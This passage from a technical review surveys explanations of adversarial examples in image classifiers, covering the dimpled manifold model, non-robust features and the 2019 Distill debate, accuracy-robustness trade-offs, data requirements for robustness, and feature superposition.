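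The autoencoders also approximated the manifold only roughly. Shamir and colleagues report an average ℓ2 distance of 7.88 between a CIFAR-10 image and its reconstruction, while a successful perturbation had an ℓ2 length of about 0.3. Even so, the on-manifold parts of perturbations were often recognisable. In an attack that turned an 8 into a 2, the on-manifold part darkened the strokes that close the loops.

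According to the model, adversarial training deepens the dimples but leaves the boundary where it is. The shortest path across the boundary then runs partly along the manifold, which would explain why perturbations that fool robust networks tend to resemble the target class. Shamir and colleagues expect training on random noise to deepen the dimples too, since most of the noise is off the manifold. But in the 2014 tests, training on noise left the error rate under FGSM at 86% or more.

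### Adversarial examples on the manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, showed that some adversarial examples lie on the manifold, so a defender could not remove them all by moving each input back onto it before classifying it. They built a dataset of letters from 1,000 fonts by shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating each letter. Because they knew the exact procedure, they could tell whether it could have produced a given altered image.

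Ordinary PGD examples left the manifold at nearly a right angle. When Stutz and colleagues looked for the closest valid letter to each one, they almost always got the original image back. They found the same on a set of real handwritten characters, where they approximated the manifold by the 50-dimensional subspace through an image's nearest neighbours. As with the dimpled manifold tests, chance explains much of this, because a random vector in 784 dimensions has about 97% of its length outside any given 50-dimensional subspace.

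They then attacked by changing the settings that generate an image instead of changing its pixels directly. For real images, they trained a separate image generator for each class so that the altered image would keep its true label. These attacks were significantly harder but succeeded. The changes, such as a missing tail on an 8 or a missing collar on a pullover, made sense to a person. Gilmer and colleagues had already found on-manifold errors in their experiment with two spheres.

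Stutz and colleagues regard on-manifold adversarial examples as ordinary generalisation errors, that is, valid images of the class that the network misclassifies. Training on them improved accuracy on new images. These examples count against any claim that the whole problem lies off the manifold. They are still compatible with the dimpled manifold model, because it is meant to explain why the closest adversarial examples are so close to the original images, and the on-manifold ones are much further away.

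They also varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000. More data made the networks more accurate on new images but had no effect on their robustness to ordinary adversarial examples. This result is harder to reconcile with Tanay and Griffin's guess that overfitting tilts a deep network's boundary, since more data should then have reduced the tilt.

### Robust networks that training misses

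Theorems about small trained networks suggest other causes. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer and two classes, trained by gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once such a network classifies every training point correctly, its loss keeps falling towards zero and its weights grow without limit. Earlier theorems show that the proportions between the weights nevertheless settle, and that they approach a stationary point of the problem

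$$\min_\theta\tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f(x_i)\ge1\ \text{ for every training point } i,$$

where f is the network's output and each label yᵢ is 1 or −1. Training therefore leans towards networks that reach a given output with small weights. This tendency, which nobody writes into the loss, is called an implicit bias. For a linear classifier, small weights mean a wide gap between the data and the boundary. In a network with a hidden layer, they can mean the opposite.

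Vardi and colleagues show this with d training points in d dimensions. Point i has a single non-zero entry, √d, in position i, and half of the points belong to each class. For d = 784, every point has a length of 28. Two networks with one hidden unit per point both output exactly 1 or −1 on the training data:

| | Weights of unit j | Bias | Change needed to reverse an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust network | 2xⱼ/d | −1 | At least √d/2, or 14 |
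| Network with smaller weights | xⱼ/d | 0 | At most 2√2, or 2.8 |

In the robust network, each point turns on its own unit and leaves the other 783 far enough off that a perturbation shorter than 14 can't turn any of them on. In the network with smaller weights, each point sits exactly at the switching point of the other 783 units. Adding 4/d times the sum of the negative points to a positive point turns on all 392 units of the negative class. Each contributes −4/784, so together they lower the output by 2, from 1 to −1. The perturbation has a length of 2.8 whatever the dimension, so it shrinks relative to the input as d grows.

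The general theorem assumes that the training points have length √d and are nearly perpendicular to each other, and that their number, m, is at most about d divided by three times the largest inner product between two of them. If the smaller class makes up a share c of the data, a perturbation of length at most a constant times √(d/m)/c flips the network's classification of every training point. The same vector works for all of them, apart from its sign, and it depends only on the training data. When the hidden layer has at least m units, Vardi and colleagues can construct a robust network that withstands perturbations of length proportional to √d, but training does not find it, whatever the network's width or initial weights.

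For randomly placed points, the limit on m is roughly √d, far below the size of any practical dataset. Experiments with d between 100 and 1,000 used up to d^1.5 points, and the same perturbation still reversed the answers on at least 92% of them while remaining much shorter than √d. Widening the hidden layer from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference. But the labels were random, so the networks could only memorise them, and both the theorem and the experiments concern only training points.

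*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) applies the same analysis to data that fall into clusters whose centres are nearly uncorrelated. The trained network also classifies new points correctly here, so its vulnerability can't come from harmful overfitting. Small ℓ2 perturbations still flip its predictions, even though robust networks that fit the data exist.

*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) comes closest to boundary tilting. It assumes the data lie in a linear subspace of the input space. The network has m hidden units whose weights start as random numbers with variance 1/d. Training changes these weights but leaves the output weights fixed at ±1/√m.

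The vulnerability in this setup comes from the part of the weights that training never changes. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to a unit's weights is a weighted sum of training inputs, so it lies in the subspace, and the part of the weights perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random initial value. If half of the m units are on for some input and the subspace has few dimensions, the output's slope off the subspace is a sum of m/2 random vectors of length about 1, each multiplied by ±1/√m. The length of that sum is about √(1/2), or 0.7. While that slope holds, a perturbation of length about 1.4 brings an output of 1 to zero, which is far smaller than the length of a d-dimensional input with entries of order 1, which is of order √d.

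The same architecture could have avoided this weakness. With the leftover parts set to zero, the network produces identical outputs on the data and does not respond to changes perpendicular to the subspace. Starting from smaller random weights, or penalising large weights during training, would shrink the leftover parts.

Here the boundary tilts without overfitting. The boundaries of Tanay and Griffin's SVMs never tilted in directions where the data don't vary, because that would have increased the weights without improving the fit. A network that starts from random weights already has a boundary tilted in those directions, and ordinary training doesn't correct it. More data from the same subspace wouldn't correct it either, which fits what Stutz and colleagues found when they varied the amount of training data. A simple example is MNIST, where some pixels near the edges are blank in every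 training digit, so the first-layer weights attached to them receive no gradient and keep their random starting values.

Real photographs don't lie in a flat subspace, and all of these networks have a single hidden layer. Daniely, reviewing the theory in 2025, also describes the theorems on trained networks as results for networks of depth two. The theorems do show that training can fail to find a robust network that the architecture could represent, for reasons other than a shortage of data or units.

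### Results from 2026

Measurements on deep networks also indicate that the decision boundary lies close to any image. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, found that the inputs a standard network confidently assigns to one class spread across nearly all the dimensions of pixel space. They infer that any image must lie close to the region for every class, including classes it looks nothing like.

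If training puts the boundary in the wrong place, a different training method might put it in a better one. Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, train a network one layer at a time, freezing each layer before starting the next. For each layer, they compare the squared distances between images of different classes with those between images of the same class, and they penalise

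$$\left|\frac{\text{distance between classes}}{\text{distance within classes}}-\alpha\right|,$$

where α is slightly above 1. A second term rewards outputs from which a fixed random classifier can tell the classes apart. The aim is to make each class compact and keep it away from the others throughout the network.

Ren and colleagues' networks, which had three hidden layers of 1,000 units, matched the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks on MNIST and on 28 × 28 greyscale CIFAR-10 images. They also lost accuracy more slowly as FGSM attacks or random noise grew stronger, and classifiers that took their input from the deeper layers were the most robust.

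An FGSM test is weak evidence of robustness for this kind of network, because its tanh units flatten out for large inputs, as sigmoid units do. Flat gradients made Biggio and colleagues' small networks look robust in 2013. An iterated attack with random starts, together with one that doesn't use gradients, would show whether the boundary has moved away from the images.

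## Predictive patterns that people do not notice

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that much of a network's sensitivity to small changes helps it classify ordinary images. Training rewards only accuracy, so a network learns any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns too faint for a person to see. A small perturbation can reverse a faint pattern, and the network then gives the wrong answer. By contrast, if a boundary tilts only because of overfitting or leftover random weights, the tilt does nothing for accuracy, and better training could remove it.

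### Useful and robust features

For two classes with labels y = ±1, Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one over the data. Its usefulness is its average correlation with the label, and its robust usefulness is what remains after the attacker has chosen the worst permitted perturbation for each image:

$$\rho=\mathbb E\big[y\,f(x)\big],\qquad \gamma=\mathbb E\Big[\min_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big].$$

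A feature is useful if ρ, its correlation with the correct label on ordinary images, is positive. It is robustly useful if γ, the same correlation under attack, is also positive. A useful non-robust feature has a positive ρ but a negative γ, so an attack makes it predict the wrong class.

A task adapted from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) shows how a more accurate classifier can be less robust. Each image has one strong pixel and 10,000 weak ones. The strong pixel equals the label in 95% of images and has the opposite sign in the rest. Each weak pixel is 0.03 times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, so on its own it predicts the label barely better than a coin toss. But averaging all the weak pixels cancels most of the noise, leaving 0.03 times the label plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The attacker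 may change every pixel by 0.06.

| Feature | Usefulness | Robust usefulness | Accuracy of a classifier that uses its sign | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong pixel | 0.90 | 0.84 | 95% | 95% |
| Average of the weak pixels | 0.95 | −0.95 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The attack moves the average from 0.03 to −0.03, the value it would have for the other class, but does not flip the strong pixel's sign. Training for accuracy favours the average because the loss does not distinguish robust features from non-robust ones.

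### A dataset of robust features

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether ordinary training gives a robust network when the training images contain mainly robust features. They first trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with PGD examples and took the outputs of its last layer before the class scores as the robust features. For each training image x, they picked another training image at random and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 gradient steps until its robust features nearly matched those of x. They then gave the adjusted image the label of x. Because they picked the starting image without regard to that label, anything else left of it should not help predict the label.

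They then trained a new network on the adjusted images in the ordinary way and tested it on unmodified test images. As a control, they built a second dataset from the features of a normally trained network. The budgets are in ℓ2 norm:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under attack, ε = 0.25 | Under attack, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
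| Ordinary, images built from robust features | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, images built from the normal network's features | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the dataset raised accuracy under the smaller attack from 4% to 48%. The new network was still much less robust than the one that supplied the features, partly because the adjusted images differ from real ones. A network trained on a version of the dataset that started from noise instead of photographs had 62% accuracy under the smaller attack on new adjusted images and 48% on real ones.

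Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, rebuilt the robust dataset and used a different attack, AutoAttack, at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 to test networks trained on it. In one example, accuracy was only 12.37%. They concluded that robust features in the data are not enough by themselves to make a network robust. The original experiment still shows that the data affect robustness, but the effect is smaller than the ℓ2 figures suggest.

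### Learning from wrong labels

The control dataset already contained a surprise, because its images looked more like their random starting images than like the class on their labels, yet a network trained on them classified 88% of real test images correctly. Ilyas and colleagues designed a cleaner test of whether invisible patterns are enough to learn from:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
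2. For every training image, choose a target class, either at random or by always taking the next class in the list, so that birds become cats and deer become dogs.
3. Perturb the image with PGD, within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, towards the target class.
4. Replace the correct label with the target class.
5. Train a new network from scratch on these images and labels alone.
6. Test it on unmodified test images with their correct labels.

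They repeated this on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet animals into nine classes, with a budget of 3:

| Training data | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, next-class targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

To a person, every image in the next-class dataset looks mislabelled, with deer labelled "dog", birds labelled "cat" and so on. Someone who learned from these labels would call every deer a dog and get every test image wrong. The network got 43.7% of the test images right, compared with 10% for guessing.

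Only the perturbation connects a perturbed deer labeled "dog" to real dogs. If it had exploited only quirks of the first network, the second network would have learned patterns that don't occur in clean photographs and so wouldn't have helped on the test set. Some of the patterns must therefore also distinguish real dogs from other animals. Overfitting alone, the cause that Tanay and Griffin proposed, can't explain this, because patterns learned by overfitting don't carry over to new images.

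From the next-class data, the new network could learn to rely on the visible animal, and so label deer as dogs, or on the faint pattern, and so label deer correctly. Its labels matched the visible-animal rule on only 16.2% of the test images. When Ilyas and colleagues built the dataset with a robust network, small perturbations could no longer add strong patterns of the target class. A new network trained on that dataset followed the visible-animal rule on 65.5% of test images and gave the correct label on 5.8%.

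### The debate in *Distill*

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published several comments on the paper and the researchers' replies. One comment was that random targets can let robust features leak into the labels. Suppose a feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can change it by 0.1. After random relabelling, the feature averages zero for both labels. The attack then moves the average to 0.1 for images labelled "cat" and −0.1 for those labelled "dog", and a network could learn to recognise real cats from that difference. If every dog is relabelled "cat" instead, the attack moves the feature only to −0.9, which still indicates a dog.

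Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured the effect by training a linear classifier on ten provably robust features. With random targets, it classified 23.5% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so part of the network's accuracy could have come from robust features. With next-class targets, it got 6.81%, worse than guessing. The next-class result is therefore better evidence for non-robust features, despite the network's lower accuracy.

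Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that a new network can't learn from in this way. His attack lowers the sum of two losses:

$$J_f(x+\delta,\,t)+\frac1{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}J_{f_i}(x+\delta,\,y).$$

The first term makes the target network f choose the wrong class t. The second keeps ten other networks, trained from different random starts, on the correct class y. The attack fooled f about as often as PGD did but almost never fooled a newly trained network. Nakkiran then repeated the next-class experiment with both attacks:

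| Attack used to build the training set | Correct labels on clean test images | Next-class labels on clean test images |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ∞ | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ2 | 2.8% | 70.8% |

With his perturbations, the new network learned the visible rule. The second term of his loss also strengthens whatever patterns the ten networks use for the correct class, so the perturbations may contain useful features that point away from the new label, rather than no useful features. In either case, they fool one network without containing patterns of the target class that other networks recognise, so such adversarial examples exist. The preference for faint patterns also depends on the attack. In the PGD rows, it was slight under his ℓ2 budget of 2.5, which is five times the original, and disappeared under an ℓ∞ budget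 of 8/255.

Nakkiran also described a task with no vulnerable direction in the data. The images are all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. With pixel values from −1 to 1, a linear classifier can resist changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including wrong ones. A change of 0.01 was then enough to alter its answer on almost every test image. When he stopped training after one epoch, the network was robust. The mechanism is the same as in Tanay and Griffin's half-image test, but in a deep network.

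Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accepted in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that adversarial examples can come from overfitting and other faults in a network. They said they had never meant to attribute all adversarial examples to useful features, or to the dataset alone. They defended the narrower claim that repairing these faults will not eliminate adversarial examples, because an accurate and well-regularised network can still rely on brittle patterns. They also saw support for their view in Nakkiran's experiment, where new networks learned nothing useful from perturbations that did not fool them. If separately trained networks learn the same non-robust features, that would explain why one perturbation often fools several of them.

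The two sides disagreed less about the evidence than their papers' titles suggest, and later work has kept both categories of adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates those that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights.

### What counts as a feature

The definition of a non-robust feature turned out to be too broad. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, looked for such features among linear functions of CIFAR-10 images of trucks and frogs. In the basis he started from, the less robust features were also less useful, so he built useful non-robust features either by adding up many weak features, as in the 10,000-pixel example, or by mixing a robust, useful feature with a non-robust, useless one.

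The mixture is a problem because it can meet the definition of a useful non-robust feature even when its only useful part is perfectly robust. Suppose u is a feature that always equals the label and that the attacker can't change, and z is pure noise with variance one that the attacker can shift by 3. The mixture (u + z)/√2 then has a usefulness of 0.71 and a robust usefulness of (1 − 3)/√2, or −1.41. Nakkiran made the more general objection that for every robust feature there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the data, so every dataset has non-robust features by this definition.

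Engstrom and colleagues conceded that the definition allows such mixtures but pointed out that the relabelling experiment rules them out as the explanation. An attack on (u + z)/√2 changes only z, so a network trained on the relabelled images would associate u with the wrong class and fail on clean images. The actual networks did much better than chance. There was still no definition that excluded the mixtures.

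*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, are small parts of robust ones rather than artefacts of the dataset. If so, the patterns that networks use are less strange than they appear from noise-like perturbations, but a network may rely on details that an attacker can easily alter.

### Other ways of learning

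Li and colleagues asked whether non-robust features are useful for anything besides predicting labels. They rebuilt the robust and non-robust datasets and trained networks on them without labels, using three methods: contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same picture; masked image modelling, which trains it to fill in missing patches; and diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. For each method, the researchers then trained a linear classifier on the network's internal features and divided its accuracy by the accuracy of the same method on the original images.

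On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across these three methods and ordinary supervised learning was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning, like a meaningless backdoor pattern that happens to appear with a label. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) cites the result as a challenge to the feature account.

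However, the comparison puts non-robust features at a disadvantage. Each image in that dataset looks like a random starting picture, and only faint patterns connect it to its label. Training without labels does not favour those patterns over the visible picture, which is unrelated to the label by design. The result does limit the sense in which non-robust features can be called "useful", but it doesn't contradict the relabelling experiment, which was about predicting labels.

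### Accuracy against robustness

If some accuracy comes from non-robust features, a network that gives them up should become less accurate. Tsipras and colleagues proved that this is unavoidable in their task. Suppose a classifier has 99% accuracy in the example with 10,000 weak pixels. The strong pixel is wrong in 5% of images, so the classifier must get at least four fifths of those right, which it can do only by siding with the weak pixels when they contradict the strong one. An attacker with a budget of 0.06 can create the same contradiction in the other 95% of images. The classifier then sides with the weak pixels again and is wrong at least four fifths of the time, so its robust accuracy is at most 0.95 × 0.2, or 19%. In general, if the strong pixel is right with probability p and the classifier's clean error rate is at most e,

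$$\text{robust accuracy}\le\frac{p}{1-p}\,e .$$

A classifier with 96% accuracy could have at most 76% robust accuracy, while one that used only the strong pixel would have 95% standard accuracy and 95% robust accuracy. More data would not help, because the limit comes from the task itself.

Ilyas and colleagues found a more gradual trade-off in a problem with two normally distributed classes. The most accurate linear classifier divides the class average in each direction by the variance in that direction, so it gives large weights to directions in which the data hardly vary. Robust training acts as if every direction had extra variance. If the class averages are ±(1, 0.1) and the variances are 1 and 0.01, the most accurate weights are (1, 10), which give 92% accuracy and a boundary only 0.20 from each class average. For one strength of robust training, their formula gives weights of about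 (0.84, 0.73), which lower accuracy to 86% but move the boundary to 0.82 from each average. The most accurate boundary is tilted towards the data, as Tanay and Griffin described, but here the tilt adds six percentage points of accuracy.

In experiments, the trade-off also depended on the amount of data. Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on subsets of several datasets and found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when images were scarce, especially on MNIST. With more images the advantage shrank, and eventually ordinary training did better. This fits the earlier results in which adversarial training helped a maxout network on MNIST and slightly hurt an Inception network on ImageNet. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 normally trained ImageNet models and found that the more accurate ones tended to have adversarial examples closer to the original images.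 The models also differed in architecture, so accuracy itself may not have been the cause.

None of this proves that classifiers of photographs must trade accuracy for robustness. Tsipras and colleagues assumed a task in which no classifier can be both robust and very accurate. Human performance suggests that object recognition may be different, though Tsipras and colleagues note that people score below the best models on some benchmarks. Ilyas and colleagues give a two-dimensional task in which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but only robust training produces it. Stutz and colleagues found that training on adversarial examples that stayed on the data manifold improved accuracy on new images.

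Recent theory also suggests that the relation between accuracy and robustness is conditional. According to *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026), raising clean accuracy lowers accuracy on perturbed inputs if the model's robustness is below one half, so more training can't fix a badly chosen model. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) attributes the trade-off to shortcuts that stop working when conditions change, and recommends using features that cause the label. Its argument is about new environments, and it reports no measurements under attack.

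### How much data robustness needs

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that robust learning can need far more examples than standard learning, even when a robust classifier exists. In their main model, an image is a fixed pattern multiplied by the image's label, 1 or −1, plus normally distributed noise in each pixel.

Suppose the pattern has 10,000 entries of 1 or −1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. A linear classifier can use a single training image, multiplied by its label, as its weights. On a new image, its score averages 10,000 in the correct direction with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so it is almost always right. But the weights contain the training image's noise, which makes their absolute values add up to about 41,000. An attacker who changes every pixel by 0.5 can therefore move the score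 by about 20,000 in the wrong direction and reverse almost every answer.

Averaging 25 training images cuts the noise in each weight from 5 to 1. The absolute values of the weights now add up to about 12,000, and the same attack removes only about 5,800 of the 10,000. The remainder is almost six standard deviations, so the classifier is robust. Testing on clean images did not show that the 24 extra images were needed.

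In the general result, one example is enough for ordinary accuracy when the noise grows no faster than the fourth root of the number of pixels, d. For robustness at a budget ε of up to 1/4, a number of examples proportional to ε²√d is enough. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can succeed with many fewer at the highest noise level. With fewer than a constant times ε²√d/log d examples, the expected robust error is about 50%, no better than always giving the same answer.

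The number of training examples needed for robustness depends on the data. If every pixel is either 1 or −1, a classifier can first round each pixel to the nearer value, which erases any perturbation smaller than 1. Schmidt and colleagues showed that this reduces the number of examples needed to one, while a purely linear classifier still needs many. MNIST pixels are almost all black or white, and adding a rounding layer gave nearly the best robustness then known at ε = 0.1. Success on MNIST is therefore weak evidence that a defence will work on photographs.

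On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network fitted the training images almost perfectly even under attack, but on test images its robust accuracy was only 47%, while its clean accuracy was about 87%. On house-number photographs, clean accuracy stopped improving with more data well before robust accuracy did. Ilyas and colleagues think their account explains this, because a network that has to ignore non-robust features gets less information from each image.

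Some of the additional data can be unlabelled. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) split the robust error into a part for accuracy and a part for stability, which measures whether perturbing an image changes the network's answer. Checking stability doesn't require the correct answer, so a network can be trained for it on unlabelled images. Training this way improved robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

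More data doesn't always close the gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary models. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) proved that it can widen the gap. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) found that a larger training set can improve a robust model's accuracy on clean images, worsen it, or do each in turn. In Stutz and colleagues' experiments, more data did not make ordinary training robust. In Schmidt and colleagues' model, by contrast, simple averaging becomes more robust with every image, so the model describes what robust learning may require better than what ordinary networks do.

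### Shared arithmetic, different causes

The feature account and the linear explanation use the same sum. For a linear feature a·x, scaled to variance one, Goh writes the robust usefulness under an ℓ∞ attack as

$$\gamma=\rho-\varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_1}{\text{standard deviation of }a\cdot x}.$$

For other norms, the dual norm replaces ‖a‖₁. The term the attacker controls is Goodfellow and colleagues' ε‖w‖₁, divided by how much the feature varies over ordinary images. In the 10,000-pixel example, many tiny changes add up to reverse the average, as the linear explanation predicts.

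The accounts differ on why networks have these weights. Goodfellow and colleagues' calculation works for any weights, meaningful or not, and they attributed adversarial examples to models being too linear. Ilyas and colleagues say that networks learn many of these weights because they improve accuracy on new images. They argue that linearity is not the whole explanation, since some adversarial examples violate local linearity and some less linear classifiers are no more robust. Their robust dataset is further evidence, because changing only the data, while keeping the same architecture and ordinary training, produced a more robust network. The accounts also imply different remedies. A more nonlinear network could still learn a brittle pattern if the pattern predicted the label, so training has to discourage such patterns explicitly.

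Useful features can't explain every case in which the linear argument works. A single gradient step can also reverse the answers of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing from data.

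## Overlapping features and oversized class regions

Ilyas and colleagues looked for brittle patterns in the data. Two newer accounts are instead based on how the trained network packs many features into a limited number of dimensions and on how much of the image space it assigns to each class.

### Three features in two dimensions

For any image, a layer outputs a list of numbers called its activations. Researchers who study the insides of networks often assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists rather than to a single unit. In m dimensions, at most m directions can be mutually perpendicular, so a layer that represents more than m features must let some overlap. This is called superposition, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues linked it to adversarial examples in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022).

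Picture three features as arrows of length 1 in a plane, 120° apart. The dot product of any two arrows is −0.5. If the features have strengths a₁, a₂ and a₃, the activations h are the sum of the three arrows multiplied by their strengths. The network reads off the first feature with a dot product:

$$v_1\cdot h=a_1-0.5\,a_2-0.5\,a_3 .$$

When only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, leaving the right answer. The network can therefore store three features in two dimensions with little error if they rarely occur together. If all three are present at strength 1, every reading is zero. An attacker can also lower the first reading from 1 to 0.8 by raising each of the other two features by 0.2, without changing the first.

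With many features, the overlaps can be much smaller. In a layer with 400 dimensions, two random directions typically have a dot product of about 0.05 in absolute value. Suppose an ordinary image contains four other features at strength 1. Their effects on a given reading have random signs and typically add up to about 0.1, which a small negative bias can suppress. An attacker who can change 400 other features by 0.1 each and choose the sign of each change adds about 0.005 per feature, or about 2 in total.

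This is the sum from the 2014 argument, with overlaps between features in place of pixel weights. It may also explain why a network would have harmful weights at all, which the dot-product argument did not. If there are more useful features than dimensions, the network can't store them all without putting some weight on unrelated features.

The combined effect is smaller under an ℓ2 limit. In the same example, the best ℓ2 attack moves the reading only 1.4 times as far as a change of the same ℓ2 size to the target feature alone. The example also lets the attacker set each feature directly, but an attacker facing an image classifier controls only the pixels and has to find pixel changes that move the features in the right way. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that the effect compounds because the features disturbed in one layer become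 the inputs to the next.

### Evidence from toy models

Elhage and colleagues studied small networks that compress a list of features x into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it:

$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\mathsf T}h+b).$$

The experimenter controls superposition through sparsity, the probability that a feature is absent from an input. Sparse features rarely interfere with each other, so the network represents more of them. *Toy Models of Superposition* reports that vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition formed, and closely followed the number of features per dimension. The adversarial perturbations were limited to a tenth of the average input's length.

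The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that the formula for these attacks does not by itself show that superposition causes the vulnerability. Another difficulty is that changing the sparsity changes the test inputs as well as the network.

Gorton and Lewis offer four lines of evidence that superposition is a major cause of adversarial examples. The first is theoretical. Superposition would explain why perturbations look like noise, since the attacker changes many features that share only their overlap with the target. It would also explain why adversarial training reduces accuracy, since a network without superposition can represent fewer features.

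For their second line of evidence, Gorton and Lewis repeated the toy experiment with 100 features, 20 dimensions and 30 levels of sparsity. They used a one-step gradient attack that starts from a slightly noisy input, because a ReLU that is off has no gradient. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a dip where the network arranged features in opposite pairs, with two features per dimension. With attacks like those of Elhage and colleagues, the correlation between vulnerability and features per dimension was about 0.99. Gorton and Lewis argue that the sparser test inputs should have weakened this trend, because they switch on fewer ReLUs and give the attacker fewer gradients to use.

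For the third line of evidence, Gorton and Lewis reversed the experiment by training the same toy networks on equal parts clean and adversarial examples. This lowered the number of features per dimension at a given level of sparsity. In one comparison, the average overlap in the ordinary network was twice that in the adversarially trained one. This result is harder to attribute to the test inputs because both networks had inputs of the same sparsity. However, the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition, so the number of features per dimension can't be the only factor. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some arrangements of overlapping features leave a network less vulnerable to attack than others.

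In these toy networks, superposition affects robustness and is itself affected by training for robustness. But toy networks only store features, so they have few other ways to be fragile.

### A proxy in ResNet18

The fourth line of evidence comes from ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet, some normally and some on adversarial examples with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 or 5. Nobody knows the full list of features in such a network, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders as a proxy. A sparse autoencoder learns a long list of directions and approximates each set of activations using a few of them. With the same number of directions allowed per input, the reconstruction error was lower for the more robust networks. Gorton and Lewis take this to mean that the robust networks have less superposition, and they could think of no other change that would lower the error.

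The feature account suggests that reduced overlap could be a side effect of adversarial training rather than the cause of robustness. If adversarial training makes a network ignore non-robust features, the network would be robust because it ignores brittle patterns. It would also have fewer features to store, so they would overlap less and an autoencoder would find fewer of them.

They also counted how many autoencoder features were active on clean and attacked images:

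| Part of the network | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

PGD nearly tripled the number of active features in the last stage, as one would expect if the attack worked by disturbing many features at once, but FGSM raised it by only 2%. The number may also have risen because an autoencoder fitted to ordinary activations needs more features to describe unusual ones, whatever made them unusual.

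The main gap, as Gorton and Lewis acknowledge, is that they can't change superposition directly in a real network and see whether robustness changes with it, so they can't tell how much of the vulnerability superposition accounts for.

### Classes squeezed through a bottleneck

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, came closer to such a test by working with classes, whose directions can be read directly from a network's last layer. They started with an artificial task in which each input lists the evidence for k classes and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. A linear network compresses the input to m dimensions and computes a score for each class. Because the labeling rule is known, they could recompute the correct label after every attack and count only attacks that left it unchanged.

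In a three-class arrangement from their paper, the class directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, −0.71). Suppose the evidence for the three classes is 0.7, 1 and 0. The first two scores are 0.7 and 1, the third is negative, and the network correctly chooses class 2. If an attacker raises the evidence for class 3 from 0 to 0.22, the first score rises by 0.16 and the second falls by 0.16. The network then switches to class 1, even though class 2 still has the most evidence and the attacker did not change the evidence for class 1 or class 2.

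If the third direction were (0.71, 0.71), extra evidence for class 3 would raise the first two scores equally, so it could not reverse their order. Both arrangements have three classes in two dimensions, so the amount of compression alone doesn't determine which attacks work.

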